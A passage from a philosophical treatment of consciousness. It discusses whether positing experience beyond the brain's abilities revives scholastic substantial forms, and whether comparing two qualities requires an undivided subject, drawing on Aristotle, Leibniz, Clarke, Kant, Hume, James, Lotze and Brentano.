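| Reductionist | Rejects the claim that they are conceivable. | Rejects the claim that she learns a fact. For Lewis, she gains abilities. | Rejects the claim that some facts about experience are not about structure and function. |
| Identity materialist | Rejects the step from conceivable to possible. | Rejects the claim that the fact is new. She already knew it under another concept. | Rejects the step from "does not follow" to "over and above". |
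| Illusionist | Rejects the assumption that the cook has a property her twin lacks. | Rejects the claim that she learns a fact about a phenomenal property. | Rejects the claim that there are any such further facts. |
| Russellian monist | Rejects the claim that a complete duplicate could lack experience. | Rejects the claim that she knew all the physical facts. | Rejects the claim that physical accounts can describe only structure and function. |
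| Dualist | Accepts every premise. | Accepts every premise. | Accepts every premise. |

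## Whether an extra essence would be an Aristotelian substance

Dualists and Russellian monists believe that experience is something more than what a brain does. Their critics sometimes complain that adding an essence of consciousness to the cook's abilities revives an idea of the scholastics, who taught Aristotle's philosophy in medieval and Renaissance universities. The scholastics thought that water had an inner form that made it cold, but scientists learned to do without such forms.

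This complaint has no standard statement, but it draws on some famous older ones. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium puts people to sleep, and they applaud when he answers that it has a "dormitive virtue". Locke made fun of the idea that a thing's qualities need an unknown support. He compared it to the belief that the world rests on an elephant, the elephant on a tortoise, and the tortoise on something, nobody knows what. Ryle mocked the ghost in the machine. Put together, the argument might go like this:

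1. Anyone who says that experience is more than the abilities believes in a hidden essence behind them.
2. Such an essence would be a substance or a substantial form, like those the scholastics believed in.
3. There are no such things, and they would explain nothing if there were.
4. So experience is not more than the abilities.

### What the scholastics believed in

A horse is a *substance* because it exists in its own right, whereas its brown colour exists only as the colour of something. Its *powers* are what it can do or undergo, such as seeing, running and whinnying. Its *essence* is what makes it a horse. The main part of that essence is its *substantial form*, the principle that makes flesh and bones into one horse. Because a horse is alive, this form is its soul. Whinnying comes from the form but isn't what makes the animal a horse.

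In *Form, Substance, and Mechanism*, Pasnau (2004) explains what such forms were for. Hot water left alone goes cold again, and William of Ockham thought that only the water's substantial form could cause this. Francisco Suárez used the same example in the 1590s, in what may be the most detailed discussion of substantial forms ever written. He argued that a natural thing needs more than a collection of faculties; it also needs a form that "rules over all those faculties" and is their source.

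That sounds much like the claim that a collection of abilities isn't enough for consciousness. But Suárez wanted to explain why a thing's powers belong together and why it returns to its natural state, not why seeing feels like anything, and he thought that water needed a form as much as a horse did. In his account, forms also produce a thing's powers, whereas Chalmers thinks that science can explain the powers without mentioning experience. The scholastic idea closest to Chalmers's extra property is probably that of a *real quality*, such as heat or colour understood as something more than the size, shape and motion of particles. Descartes wanted to do without real qualities too.

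A substantial form wasn't a separate thing either. Thomas Aquinas held that form and matter exist only together, and the scholastics made an exception only for the human soul. But Descartes described the forms he rejected as true substances, and the chemist Robert Boyle made a similar complaint. Pasnau thinks it should be a scandal that this misreading became so common, although the Aristotelians encouraged it by calling a form an "incomplete substance". Suárez used that term to mean only that a form is part of a substance.

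The modern complaint is that someone has added a thing to the world, that the addition explains nothing, and that it comes from mistaking a noun for the name of a thing. One of these objections can apply to a view when the others don't.

### Adding a thing

Substance dualists do add a thing, but accusing Descartes of believing in substantial forms is odd, since he did so much to get rid of them. He told his follower Regius that he didn't need them to explain anything in nature. He kept one, the human soul, which he called the true substantial form of man. Pasnau points out that even this soul didn't play the usual role of a substantial form. A scholastic soul regulates the whole body and keeps it alive, whereas Descartes's soul acts directly on one small gland in the brain and leaves at death because the body's machinery has already failed.

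Adding an entity to a theory is sometimes justified. Astronomers posited an unseen planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and then found Neptune. To refute a substance dualist, one has to show either that we don't need the extra substance to explain anything or that it could not do what the dualist says it does.

The accusation does not apply to property dualists, who add a property to things that already exist. Something must have that property, but it can be the cook or her brain. The accusation would apply only if somebody showed that nothing physical could have such a property.

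Russellian monists don't add an extra thing either, since they describe what ordinary physical things are like apart from what those things do. *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness* cites Simon Blackburn as a forerunner of this line of thought. He noted in 1990 that physical reality seems to consist of dispositions, while consciousness seems to be categorical. A categorical property is one that something has whether or not it ever does anything as a result. If experience is categorical, it is a natural candidate for the inner nature that physics leaves out.

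### Explaining nothing

Descartes made the accusation behind Molière's joke about thirty years earlier. He argued that the scholastics admitted they didn't understand particular substantial forms, so attributing an action to a form meant attributing it to something they didn't understand, which "explains nothing". He was right that they admitted this. According to Pasnau, John Duns Scotus compared people who talk about substances to a blind man who can construct valid arguments about colours.

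The would-be doctor's answer has some content, because it implies that the sleep comes from something in the opium and not from the patient's trust in the doctor. One could test this by giving some patients a pill that only looks and tastes like opium. But he doesn't go on to look for the substance responsible, morphine, as a chemist would.

A dormitive virtue is an ability, so the joke also applies to anyone who says that the cook tells red from green because she has the power to discriminate colours. Reductionists can avoid the joke by describing how the cells in her eyes and brain enable her to do so. A substance dualist who says that the mind can think because thinking is its essence has no such description.

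Chalmers treats experience as something to be explained, like the sleep opium causes, and not as an explanation, like its dormitive virtue. The accusation has more force against the laws he proposes. Saying that a law of nature connects a certain brain process with the look of red says little more than that they go together. Newton couldn't derive his law of gravitation from anything more basic either, but its single formula covers falling apples, tides and moons. A law about experience would need to cover many cases in the same way, and nobody has yet confirmed one that does.

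Russellian monists are more open to this objection, because the inner natures they believe in make no difference to the equations of physics. They can reply that we know one inner nature, our own experience, and that they bring in the others to explain where experience comes from. But they haven't yet shown how these natures combine to produce it.

### Mistaking a noun for a thing

In *Two conceptions of consciousness and why only the neo-Aristotelian one enables us*, Smit and Hacker (2020) argue that the mistake of treating the mind as an entity begins with grammar. Because "the mind" is a noun, we ask what kind of entity it names, which they find as misleading as asking what kind of entity a number is. When someone changes her mind, nothing inside her is swapped for something else. For them, having a mind means having certain powers, chiefly the powers to reason and to act for reasons that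 come with language.

Smit and Hacker make the same complaint about neuroscientists who reject Descartes's soul and then identify the mind with the brain. When a driver notices that the fuel light is flashing, some neuroscientists say that she has become conscious of a representation of the light in her brain. Smit and Hacker answer that she is conscious of the light itself, and that the driver is conscious, not a system in her head.

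We can test the accusation by leaving out the noun. Chalmers can ask why it hurts when the cook burns her hand and certain nerve cells fire, without using the words "mind", "consciousness" or "experience". Smit and Hacker think no mystery remains once we have described how she behaves and what her cells do. They may be right, but that is the reductionist's claim, and the grammar of "mind" doesn't support it.

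Descartes argued for an immaterial mind, for example on the ground that he could doubt whether he had a body but not whether he was thinking. Grammar may have made his conclusion feel natural, but his arguments need separate answers. The charge that grammar misleads us works better against the feeling that every power must belong to something with an inner nature. Sentences need subjects, so when we say that a particle resists, we expect something to do the resisting. But a grammatical subject doesn't always refer to a thing, as in "it is raining".

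The psychologist Iris Berent points to habits of thought rather than grammar. She thinks the hard problem seems hard partly because people are intuitive dualists, who think of minds as distinct from bodies, and intuitive essentialists, who think that what makes a living thing what it is lies inside its body. In 2023 she published five experiments on how people without philosophical training judge cases like Mary's. Participants thought a new experience would transform a person only if it seemed rooted in the body, so seeing colour for the first time counted as a bigger change than learning how colour vision works. They also expected the experience to change the person's body. The more strongly participants leaned towards dualism in general, the greater the transformation they expected.

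These results are a problem for anyone who cites the popular reaction to Mary as evidence that experience isn't physical, since people seem to react that way partly because they think of seeing as something bodily. But Berent accepts that the results can't establish what consciousness is. A child who believes that whales aren't fish because a cartoon character said so believes something true for a poor reason. An explanation of where a belief comes from counts against it only if it shows that people would be just as sure of the belief if it were false. Berent's explanation may show this for quick judgements about Mary. But Chalmers would reply, as he does to illusionists, that his evidence for believing he is in pain is the pain itself.

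### The soul in Aristotle

Aristotle's view of the soul differed from the one Descartes attacked. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle says that "substance" can mean matter, form, or the compound of the two, and that the soul is a substance only in the sense of form. If an axe were a living body, its soul would be what makes it an axe. If an eye were an animal, its soul would be sight, and an eye that can't see is an eye only in name, like the eye of a statue. He thinks there is no need to ask whether soul and body are one, any more than whether a piece of wax and the shape stamped on it are one.

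Aristotle's soul is like an axe's ability to cut, which isn't another part alongside the blade and the handle. He writes that the soul "is not a body but something relative to a body." An animal has a soul even when it is asleep, just as a person has knowledge even when she isn't using it, and being awake is like using the knowledge. In the same way, the sleeping cook's ability to tell red from green is distinct from her use of it in the kitchen. So the soul isn't consciousness. Plants have souls too, because they feed themselves and grow.

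Aristotle explains souls through their powers, which are nutrition, perception, desire, movement and thought. Just as every figure is a triangle, a square or some other particular figure, every soul is the soul of a plant, an animal or a person. He therefore calls it absurd to look for a general definition that leaves out what is peculiar to each kind. To say what a power is, one must first say what using it is, and before that, what it deals with, such as food or colours. An essence hidden behind the abilities would have no place in this account. The power to think may be an exception, because he says that it seems to be a different kind of soul and that it alone can exist apart from the rest.

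The idea of a form *behind* the abilities grew stronger after Aristotle. According to Pasnau, Aristotle often writes as if a thing's form simply were its function, while the later scholastics treated the form as an inner cause that produces the function. Aquinas falls between them. He agreed that a dead person's hand is no longer a real hand, and noted that it can't do what hands do, but he called this loss of function only a *sign* that the soul has gone. The complaint about hidden essences therefore fits Aquinas and Suárez better than it fits Aristotle.

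### Perceiving as sifting

Aristotle also comes close to the idea that experience is discrimination, since he uses the verb *krinein* for what the senses do. *Perception as a Discriminative Activity* credits Theodor Ebert with showing that the verb mainly means "discriminate" or "discern", and that the older translation, "judge", is misleading. The word seems originally to have meant sifting, as with grain in a sieve.

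Aristotle's best example is touch. Your hand doesn't feel water at its own temperature, only water that is hotter or colder. He concludes that a sense is a kind of mean between extremes, and that the middle can discriminate because it contrasts with both. In the same way, the eye must be neither white nor black to see both.

Ebert thinks that discriminating always involves two qualities, because a perceiver who tells x from y also tells y from x. The chapter gives several reasons for doubting this. Ebert's formula doesn't explain how the perceiver registers x or y. People also miss surprisingly large changes in what they are looking at. Suppose the cook is looking at a tomato on a green cloth, and someone swaps the cloth for a blue one without her noticing. She perceives the tomato's red exactly as before. The red was already distinct from blue when there was no blue to see, so green had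 no special part in her perceiving it. Aristotle also says that sight discriminates darkness, and in complete darkness there is nothing visible to compare it with.

The philosopher Klaus Corcilius proposes that the soul itself is the neutral point, located somewhere in the heart, and that it discriminates each incoming quality from itself. This explains how someone can perceive a single quality. *Perception as a Discriminative Activity* objects that Aristotle finds it absurd to give the soul a place. It argues that in the passage about touch, the organ, or the animal, discriminates because of its soul, which isn't a small perceiver inside it.

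This dispute matters to reductionists. If discriminating always meant comparing two things that are present, a cook in a room where everything was the same red would have nothing to discriminate, although she would surely see red. Reductionists can reply that she discriminates red from green even with nothing green present, because she is in a state that she would not have been in if the room had been green.

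The chapter also argues that *krinein* keeps some of its legal meaning of deciding a case with authority. Aristotle compares discriminating opposites to using a straight edge, which shows which lines are straight and which are bent. In his view, a healthy sense is the final authority on its own objects, as sight is on colour. This is more than responding differently to different things, which a photodiode also does. We have to decide what a photodiode's beeps mean before we can call one right or wrong.

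### Smelling and smelly air

Aristotle saw that being changed by something isn't enough for perceiving it. A strong cheese makes the air around it smelly, but the air doesn't smell the cheese. He asks what smelling is besides being changed in this way, and answers that it is *perceiving*. Caston (2002), in *Aristotle on Consciousness*, points out that this mostly restates the difference, and looks for the rest of the answer in the *Physics*, where Aristotle says that living things are aware of the changes they undergo when they perceive, whereas lifeless things are unaware of theirs.

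On Caston's interpretation, this awareness belongs to the perceiving itself, because a single act of seeing is about the blue of the sky and also, "on the side", about itself. If seeing became conscious only through a second perception directed at it, and that perception also had to be conscious, it would need a third, and so on. Rosenthal stops this regress differently, by allowing that the thought that makes a state conscious need not itself be conscious. Caston thinks Aristotle can better answer a common objection to theories like Rosenthal's, which is that thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious, so it's unclear why thinking about a mental state should make that state conscious. If a state becomes conscious only by being about itself, a stone can't become conscious, because it isn't about anything.

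This account treats awareness as part of perceiving, and Caston thinks it leaves room for a naturalistic view of the mind. But he also finds a hint in Aristotle that an experience involves more than what it represents. Aristotle says that what sees is "in a way coloured". Caston takes him to mean that seeing blue has a character of its own, connected with the colour but not itself blue, and describes the remarks as stabs at a solution. Anyone who thinks that the air and the nose differ only in what they can do must also explain this character. We don't know what Aristotle would have said about the hard problem. Closer To Truth's *Aristotle’s Hylomorphism* notes that he never asks why experience should feel like anything.

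### Was Aristotle a functionalist?

Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, and usually add that it could exist in any material with the right organisation. In 1973 Hilary Putnam, then the best-known functionalist, remarked that he and his colleagues were interested in form and not matter, "as Aristotle saw". Green (1998), in *The thoroughly modern Aristotle*, traces the debate that his remark started. By 1990 Christopher Shields was calling Aristotle the first functionalist.

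Shields had some evidence. Aristotle defines an eye by its ability to see, which suggests that anything that sees is an eye. He also says that an old man with a young man's eye would see as a young man does, so at least some parts can be replaced. He goes further in the *Metaphysics*, where he argues that bronze, stone and wood aren't part of what a circle is, because circles can be made of any of them. Even if every circle we had seen were bronze, bronze still wouldn't be part of what a circle is, though we would find it hard to think of a circle without it. We have only found the human form in flesh and bones, and Aristotle wonders whether the same is true of them.

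Green replies that the passages about eyes concern ordinary living eyes, and that Aristotle becomes ambivalent later in the passage about circles, where he sees a danger of agreeing with the Pythagoreans. In *On the Soul*, Aristotle ridicules the Pythagorean stories in which any soul can enter any body. He also says that only a body that still has its soul is potentially alive, so even a fresh corpse is the wrong material. Someone who thought this would probably not have accepted a mind made of beer cans and string, an example that modern functionalists have discussed.

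Myles Burnyeat raised a deeper objection, that Aristotle's concept of matter was not ours. We think matter could exist without life or awareness, so we want to know how they arise from it. Burnyeat thought Aristotle took life and awareness as basic and saw nothing to explain. If so, Aristotle's theory can't help modern functionalists, who start from our concept of matter. Putnam and Martha Nussbaum answered that Aristotle defends form in the same way for all substances, including lifeless ones, so his defence can't depend on anything inexplicable about life or mind.

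Green concludes that Aristotle defined perception and other vital processes by their functions, but did not think those functions could be reproduced in a different kind of body. This seems right, and reductionists need only the first claim. One can hold that seeing is nothing more than using certain abilities, and also that only animals with living eyes and brains could have those abilities. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on Aristotle's authority, because scholars have read him as a physicalist, a property dualist, a functionalist and a substance dualist, often when that view was in fashion. Green quotes John Philoponus, who noticed in the sixth century that commentators like to find their own doctrines in Aristotle.

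### Philosophers who accept the label

Some present-day philosophers accept the label "Aristotelian" and hold a view called *hylomorphism*, from the Greek words for matter and form. In *Hylomorphism and the Construct of Consciousness*, William Jaworski says that form, which he calls structure, is a basic feature of nature but not an extra entity. Suppose that some further thing joins Socrates's parts into one man. Something must then join that thing to Socrates. If this takes another thing, the regress never ends. If it takes nothing more, Socrates could have joined his parts himself. Jaworski therefore treats structuring as something Socrates does for as long as he lives, holding himself together as matter enters and leaves his body.

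Seeing a tomato is likewise a structured activity. Socrates has the power to see it, and the tomato has the power to be seen. As he moves around it, his eyes, muscles and brain work together to show him one uniformly red thing from many angles. For Jaworski, a description of these powers, the parts involved and how they are coordinated would cover everything about the experience, including how the tomato looks. A blind person still wouldn't learn from it what seeing red is like, just as nobody learns to throw a baseball from a complete description of throwing one.

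Unlike reductionists, he thinks physics can't describe the coordination, because the coordination belongs to the whole animal. So he can agree with Jackson that Mary learns new facts when she leaves her room, if all she knew before was physics. But he thinks a description that includes the coordination leaves out nothing about experience. In his view, Chalmers's concept of consciousness depends on a theory that rejects hylomorphism, much as the concept of vital spirit depended on vitalism.

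Chalmers can accept that seeing is a coordinated activity and still ask why it feels like something. Jaworski replies that this question assumes hylomorphism is false, because on his view some coordinated activities *are* experiences. But he says he is only trying to show that hylomorphists don't face a hard problem, not to prove hylomorphism. Identity materialists can likewise say that some brain processes are experiences, and Chalmers will ask both groups for a reason to accept the identity. Chalmers's question doesn't need a special theory of consciousness, since Schwitzgebel's definition by examples is enough to raise it.

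Integrated information theory has also attracted Aristotelians, and the philosopher Matthew Owen has argued that the two have common ground. Tononi counts a complex as one thing and a heap of sand as many because the complex has causal powers as a whole, and a scholastic would distinguish a horse from a heap in a similar way. But Tononi's subject of experience is a network in the brain, whereas Aristotle's is the animal. On Aristotle's view, the soul also lasts through dreamless sleep, when Tononi would expect the network to have broken up.

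The philosopher Edward Feser (2014) argues that materialists and Cartesians share a conception of matter that goes back to Galileo and Descartes. This conception excludes qualities such as colour as we experience them, so Descartes had to put them in an immaterial mind. Materialists, who reject such a mind, have nowhere to put them. If this is right, Chalmers's problem comes from the conception of matter that replaced substantial forms, and it makes little sense to accuse him of bringing the forms back. Feser (2020) would restore the older conception, on which colours really are in objects, and animals that can feel are irreducibly different from plants and stones although all of them are material.

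Burnyeat agreed that Aristotle's theory belongs with Aristotle's conception of matter, but thought that we can't return to that conception. Physicists and chemists have explained a great deal with the newer one, and anyone who gives it up needs to explain the same things equally well. The older conception also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Even if redness is in the tomato, we still have to explain why the tomato looks red to the cook and doesn't look any way to the table under it. Feser can answer that the cook is a sentient animal and the table isn't, which is true, but this is close to Aristotle's answer about the smelly air.

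## The argument that comparing two things requires a single undivided subject

Aristotle thought that each sense discriminates within its own range. Sight tells white from black, and taste tells sweet from bitter. But a cook with sugar on her finger can also tell its whiteness from its sweetness. Neither sight nor taste can do this alone, because each perceives only one of the two qualities. Aristotle argues in *On the Soul* that whatever tells them apart must be a single thing. Some later philosophers went further and concluded that whatever discriminates has no parts at all. If they are right, reductionists are wrong about discrimination itself, and not only about how things feel, because no amount of integration among a brain's billions of parts would amount to telling two things apart.

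### White and sweet

Aristotle argues that white and sweet must both be present to "something that is one and single" for the difference between them to be discerned. If two separate things could discriminate them, he says, the difference would be apparent even if I perceived the sweet and you perceived the white. But it wouldn't be apparent to either of us, because neither of us would know what the other perceived. Both qualities must also be present at the same moment, because anyone who says that white and sweet are different means that they are different now.

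Aristotle also believed that a sense takes on the quality it perceives, which makes it hard to see how one undivided thing could perceive white and black at once. Modrak (1981) explains in *Koinē Aisthēsis and the Discrimination of Sensible Differences in de Anima III.2* that he thought the two contrary changes would cancel out. He answered by comparing the faculty that discriminates to a point. Some commentators take him to mean a point on a line, where one segment ends and the next begins. Modrak prefers the centre of a circle, where many lines meet, because there are five senses and a point on a line joins only two segments. On this reading, the faculty is one where its lines meet and many elsewhere, so a thing with parts could have this kind of unity.

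The argument for a subject without parts needs more steps:

1. To discriminate A from B, a single thing must have both A and B present to it.
2. If that thing has parts, then either one part has both A and B, or different parts have one each.
3. Parts that have only one each do not discriminate A from B, even together.
4. If one part has both, we can ask the same question about that part, and so on until we reach something without parts.
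5. So what discriminates A from B has no parts.

Aristotle's example supports the first premise, but it doesn't show that whatever makes the comparison has no parts, because a single thing can have parts, as a university has colleges. The conclusion follows only if the third premise holds for every way parts can work together, including ways that two people never do. The fourth step also assumes that the search for smaller parts ends.

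### Leibniz brings back substantial forms

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz used the requirement of unity to argue for the substantial forms that Descartes had rejected. In his 1695 essay, translated as *A New System of the nature and communication of substances*, he describes giving up scholastic philosophy for mechanics as a young man. He still thought he had been right to despise people who explained things only by "forms" and "faculties", from which we learn nothing. But he had come to believe that matter alone could not explain what makes anything a single thing.

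Any piece of matter has parts, and those parts have parts. We speak of an army, a flock or a pond full of fish as if each were one thing, and Leibniz thought a watch was no different. Even if its parts were fastened together inseparably, they would still be many. Yet he argued that there can't be many things unless some things are each truly one. He thought that a soul or form provides this unity, which corresponds to what each of us calls "I", and that no machine or mass of matter has it, however well organised. So he had to "bring back and (as it were) rehabilitate substantial forms".

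Harmer (2021), in *The Discreteness of Matter*, finds this argument in Leibniz's writings from the 1670s until as late as 1714, and sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Matter is a plurality of parts, without end.
2. A plurality of parts is not truly one thing.
3. A substance must be truly one thing.
4. So matter is not a substance.

Someone could reject the first premise by saying that the whole physical world is a single substance whose regions are not separate parts. Harmer thinks Leibniz could reply that neighbouring pieces of matter move differently, so each has its own boundary. Leibniz compared matter to a tunic with folds inside folds, each moving in its own way although the cloth never tears.

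The critics who call an essence of consciousness a scholastic relic therefore have an argument to answer. Leibniz knew their complaint and agreed with much of it. He wrote that nobody should use substantial forms to solve particular problems in natural science, just as nobody should mention the soul when explaining in detail how an animal's body works. Since he never used forms in that way, Molière's joke about opium doesn't apply to them.

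His argument has other weaknesses. There may not have to be things that are one in his strict sense, since matter might have smaller and smaller parts without end and still contain armies and watches. And if there are things without parts, they need not be minds. An electron has no known parts, but that doesn't make it a mind. Leibniz needs a reason to believe that the cook is one thing without parts and not a very large collection. Her impression that she is one isn't enough, and the argument from comparing is meant to supply the reason.

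### Can a whole do what none of its parts can?

Between 1706 and 1708 Samuel Clarke, a theologian and defender of Newton's physics, argued with the freethinker Anthony Collins about whether matter can think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, Clarke used what Kant later named the "Achilles" argument, after the strongest Greek warrior at Troy.

*Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (Attfield, 1977) reconstructs this argument. Clarke held that a compound's qualities result from qualities of the same sort in its parts, as the weight of a horse and cart is the horse's weight plus the cart's. So if a brain were conscious, its consciousness would have to result from something like consciousness in each of its parts. But a thinker isn't made up of smaller thinkers. Since all matter has parts, or at least God could divide it, Clarke concluded that consciousness belongs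 to something immaterial.

Collins and Clarke both believed that any body consists of distinct parts, as *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (2008) notes, so Collins could not reply that a brain is indivisible. Instead he gave examples of wholes with powers that their parts lack. A ball is round, but its roundness isn't the sum of smaller roundnesses. A musical instrument can produce a harmony that none of its parts could produce alone. Barham and Keck, in *Does Matter Think?*, reprint a passage from 1707 in which Collins suggests that the particles of a brain might produce thought together in the same way. Separately, they would no more be conscious than the scattered parts of something sweet would taste sweet.

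Clarke thought these examples supported his view. If you cut a circle into arcs, every arc still fits the circle's equation, x² + y² = r², so round things consist of curved things. A harmony, like the notes that make it up, is motion in the instrument and sound in the listener's mind. The smell of a rose, another of Collins's examples, is an effect on the person who smells it, not a quality of the rose. None of these examples shows motion adding up to anything except more motion.

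Attfield thinks Collins's case looks thin, given how much Collins and Clarke agreed on. Three centuries of chemistry and biology have made it look better. William Uzgalis points out that the discovery of organic molecules, cells and organs underlines the importance of properties that depend on organisation. A cell is alive, for example, although none of its molecules is. Clarke could still answer that a living cell is only a lot of molecules moving in a complicated way, and Chalmers relies on much the same point in his argument about structure and function. The example of the cell shows that a whole can do things its parts can't, but it doesn't show that experience is one of those things.

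In 1767, the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn argued that if each part of a thinker had only one of the concepts in a thought, neither the parts nor their sum would have the whole thought, and the thinker could not remember, ponder or compare. Textor (2023), in *Lotze on Comparison and the Unity of Consciousness*, illustrates this with Muhammad Ali's two-word poem "Me, We". If Dick writes one of the words and Harriet the other, neither has written the poem. Kant attacked Mendelssohn's argument in 1781, in the second paralogism of the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

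Kant replied that the unity of a thought may be *collective*, the joint work of several things, as the movement of a body combines the movements of its parts. Suppose Dick writes "Me" on a sheet of paper, and this leads Harriet to write "We" on the same sheet. They have written a two-word poem together. Nothing in the concept of a thought prevents thinking from being like this, though perhaps it isn't.

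Kant also explained why the self seems to have no parts. According to *The Simplicity of the Soul* (Bennett 1967), he held that to regard something as having parts, I must bring the parts together in a judgement. I can't do this to the "I" that is judging, so I never find any parts in it. But this is a fact about how I think and implies nothing about what I am made of, just as a camera's absence from its own photographs doesn't show that the camera has no parts.

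To test the idea that a mind cannot divide, Bennett imagines that the body of a man called Smith splits in two, and each half grows into a complete person who remembers Smith's life. A follower of Descartes might say that only one of them can have Smith's mind, and that this one will know it. But both may think, "It's quite clear that I am Smith," and if they do, he is wrong. I can't imagine being two people at once, but that doesn't show that a mind could never become two.

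### Where an undivided soul would be

Clarke apparently believed that everything that exists, including the soul, must take up space. Collins objected that God could then split a soul, so by Clarke's reasoning a soul could not be conscious. Clarke answered that something that takes up space may still be impossible to split, as he thought space itself was. But then God could also have made matter that is impossible to split, and Clarke's argument would not show that such matter cannot think.

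David Hume asks a similar question about souls in *Of the immateriality of the soul* (1739). He starts from the argument that an indivisible thought can't be joined to a divisible body. Would the thought be on the left of the body or on the right, on the surface or in the middle? Hume accepts this argument for tastes and desires, which have no length. But he thinks the sight of a table is extended, with a left side, a right side and a shape. So he asks believers in an indivisible soul where the soul is in relation to that sight. If it is at one end, it misses the rest, and if it is at every point, the soul is extended too.

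This is a problem for the argument from comparing. Suppose the cook sees a red tomato to the left of a green one. If her experience has a red part to the left of a green part, it is strange to say that something without parts has it. Defenders can answer that an experience of something long need not be long, any more than the word "long" is. Hume could not accept that answer, because he believed our idea of extension copies an extended impression. Few philosophers now think experiences represent things by copying them, so his reason for rejecting the answer is much less persuasive now.

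*Hume's Reply to the Achilles Argument* maintains that Hume meant all this seriously, not as satire. *Hume on Local Conjunction and the Soul* rejects as fallacious his related argument that nothing can be in the same place as all of a person's perceptions.

Hume's further objection doesn't depend on place. He said that if a substance is anything that could exist by itself, then each perception is a substance and doesn't need a soul to support it. Attfield replies that thoughts can't exist by themselves, because they are always somebody's. If Hume is right, though, only other perceptions could compare the cook's perceptions.

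### Twelve men and one sentence

Some of Hume's successors, the associationists, held that a mind consists of ideas linked together. On their view, someone who thinks of A and B together just has an idea of A and an idea of B. William James attacked this view in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He imagines giving each of twelve men a different word of a twelve-word sentence, and argues that whether the men stand in a row or crowd together, and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody will be thinking of the whole sentence.

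James says that an idea of a plus an idea of b doesn't make an idea of both, just as a² + b² doesn't equal (a + b)². If a is 3 and b is 4, the first sum is 25 and the second is 49. The missing 24 is 2ab, which comes from multiplying the two numbers together. James doesn't pursue the comparison, but it suggests that his opponents left out interaction between the parts. The twelve men, like the photodiodes in Tononi's camera, don't affect one another, whereas the cells of a brain do. Anyone who thinks that consciousness requires integration can therefore agree with James that the men aren't enough to form a single consciousness.

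James was really arguing against the idea that feelings can add up to a bigger feeling. If you pack a hundred feelings close together, he says, each stays exactly as it was. A consciousness of the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and a completely new fact. His students used to object that the taste of lemonade consists of the tastes of lemon and sugar. James answered that although the drink contains both ingredients, its taste does not contain their tastes, but is a new taste that resembles both.

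James did not deny that a new state of mind could arise when many events occur together in a brain. A reductionist can therefore say that a thought is a single state of a whole brain, not a collection of smaller thoughts. James also considered the view that the brain's many processes affect a soul, which then has the single thought. He called this the "line of least logical resistance", but left the soul out of his psychology because we directly know only the state of consciousness, not a soul that has it.

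Later in the book, in a passage that Textor quotes, James turns this into a question for believers in the soul. If the self can compare two things without being the idea of either, as they say, why shouldn't the passing "pulse of thought" compare them directly? The first premise requires only a single thing to which A and B are both present, and a momentary thought could be that thing. Aristotle required A and B to be present at the same time, but his argument doesn't require whatever compares them to exist before or afterwards. Even to compare today's soup with yesterday's, the cook only has to remember yesterday's soup now.

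### Holding two colours together and apart

The German philosopher Hermann Lotze (1817–1881), whom James admired, examined what comparing involves. Suppose the cook wants to know which of two blue plates is darker. She looks at one while staying aware of the other, then moves her attention across and notices how the colour changes. She could not compare them if she lost all awareness of one plate, or if the two blues blended into one in her mind. Lotze therefore said that comparing holds two things together and apart at the same time. He concluded that whatever does this must be an indivisible unity, and that this is a sufficient reason to believe in an indivisible soul.

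Textor thinks Lotze's argument fails to prove that there is a simple thinker, and he cites James's question as a sign that it falls short. But he thinks it is a good argument that *consciousness* is indivisible, meaning that the cook's consciousness of the two blues isn't put together from a consciousness of one and a consciousness of the other.

In one of Textor's examples, a parent and child, Otto and Matilda, agree to compare the shades of blue on two walls. Matilda looks at the left wall and says it looks rather light. Otto looks at the right wall and says it looks rather dark. Both now know that the left wall is lighter, but neither of them *sees* the difference, and no third thing made up of the two sees it either. Textor distinguishes seeing a difference from knowing that there is one, and holds that comparing in Lotze's sense leads to seeing it.

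Franz Brentano, who had read Lotze with enthusiasm, used a more extreme example in 1874. A blind man can't compare colours with sounds, and neither can a deaf man. Brentano thought it ridiculous to suggest that the two could do it together because one hears and the other sees. It would make no difference if they lived in the same house, or even if their bodies had grown together.

Some activities can be shared. To play a tune on the piano is to press certain keys in a certain order, so two people can play it by each pressing half the keys. Textor calls an account of this kind a *principle of unity*. He thinks we have no such principle for comparing, and that Brentano's example makes it seem absurd to ask for one.

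Lotze also considered whether science might find such a principle. The most tempting model was the way forces combine. If you push a ball north with a force of 3 units and east with a force of 4, the result is the same as a single push of 5 units in a direction between the two, since 3² + 4² = 5². But the single force doesn't contain the other two, and infinitely many other pairs would have produced it. The colours the cook compares don't merge this way. Lotze and Textor conclude that we shouldn't expect a principle like this for consciousness.

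This shows only that consciousness doesn't combine things as forces do. Other kinds of combination preserve what goes into them. For instance, two notes played together reach the ear as one complicated vibration, but a listener can still pick out both.

Another problem is that the examples begin with two people, and nothing in them makes the two people one. Suppose surgeons connected the blind man's brain to the deaf man's so thoroughly that someone could now compare a colour with a sound. We would say that one subject had both, and this subject would have two heads. So the examples are good evidence that comparing takes one subject, but not that the subject has no parts. Brentano says that no connection between the men would be enough, but his only reason is that the idea of such a connection seems absurd. Textor discusses one possible connection, in which one person's experiences trigger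 memories in the other, and objects that a man blind from birth has no memories of colour to trigger. That is a good objection to this connection, but it doesn't apply to every possible connection.

A reductionist may be able to accept Textor's conclusion. A football team's victory depends on eleven players, but it doesn't consist of eleven smaller victories. Similarly, an experience could depend on many parts of a brain without consisting of smaller experiences. Lotze's student Carl Stumpf thought that we distinguish hearing from seeing within an experience by attending to what we hear or see, much as we pick out part of a view by attending to a dog in a meadow. On his view, the hearing and the seeing aren't pieces from which the experience was built. This view fits Edelman's theory, on which an experience is one state of the dynamic core, better than it fits a theory that simply adds separate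 abilities together.

### A circuit that subtracts

A circuit can receive the numbers 5 and 3 and output their difference, 2. Most such circuits work on binary digits, in which 5 is 101 and 3 is 011. In the right-hand column, the circuit calculates 1 − 1 = 0. In the middle column, it has to take 1 from 0, so it borrows from the left-hand column and gets 1. In the left-hand column, it calculates 1 − 0, subtracts the borrowed 1, and gets 0. The answer is 010, which is 2. No column receives a 5 or a 3, but the answer depends on both numbers.

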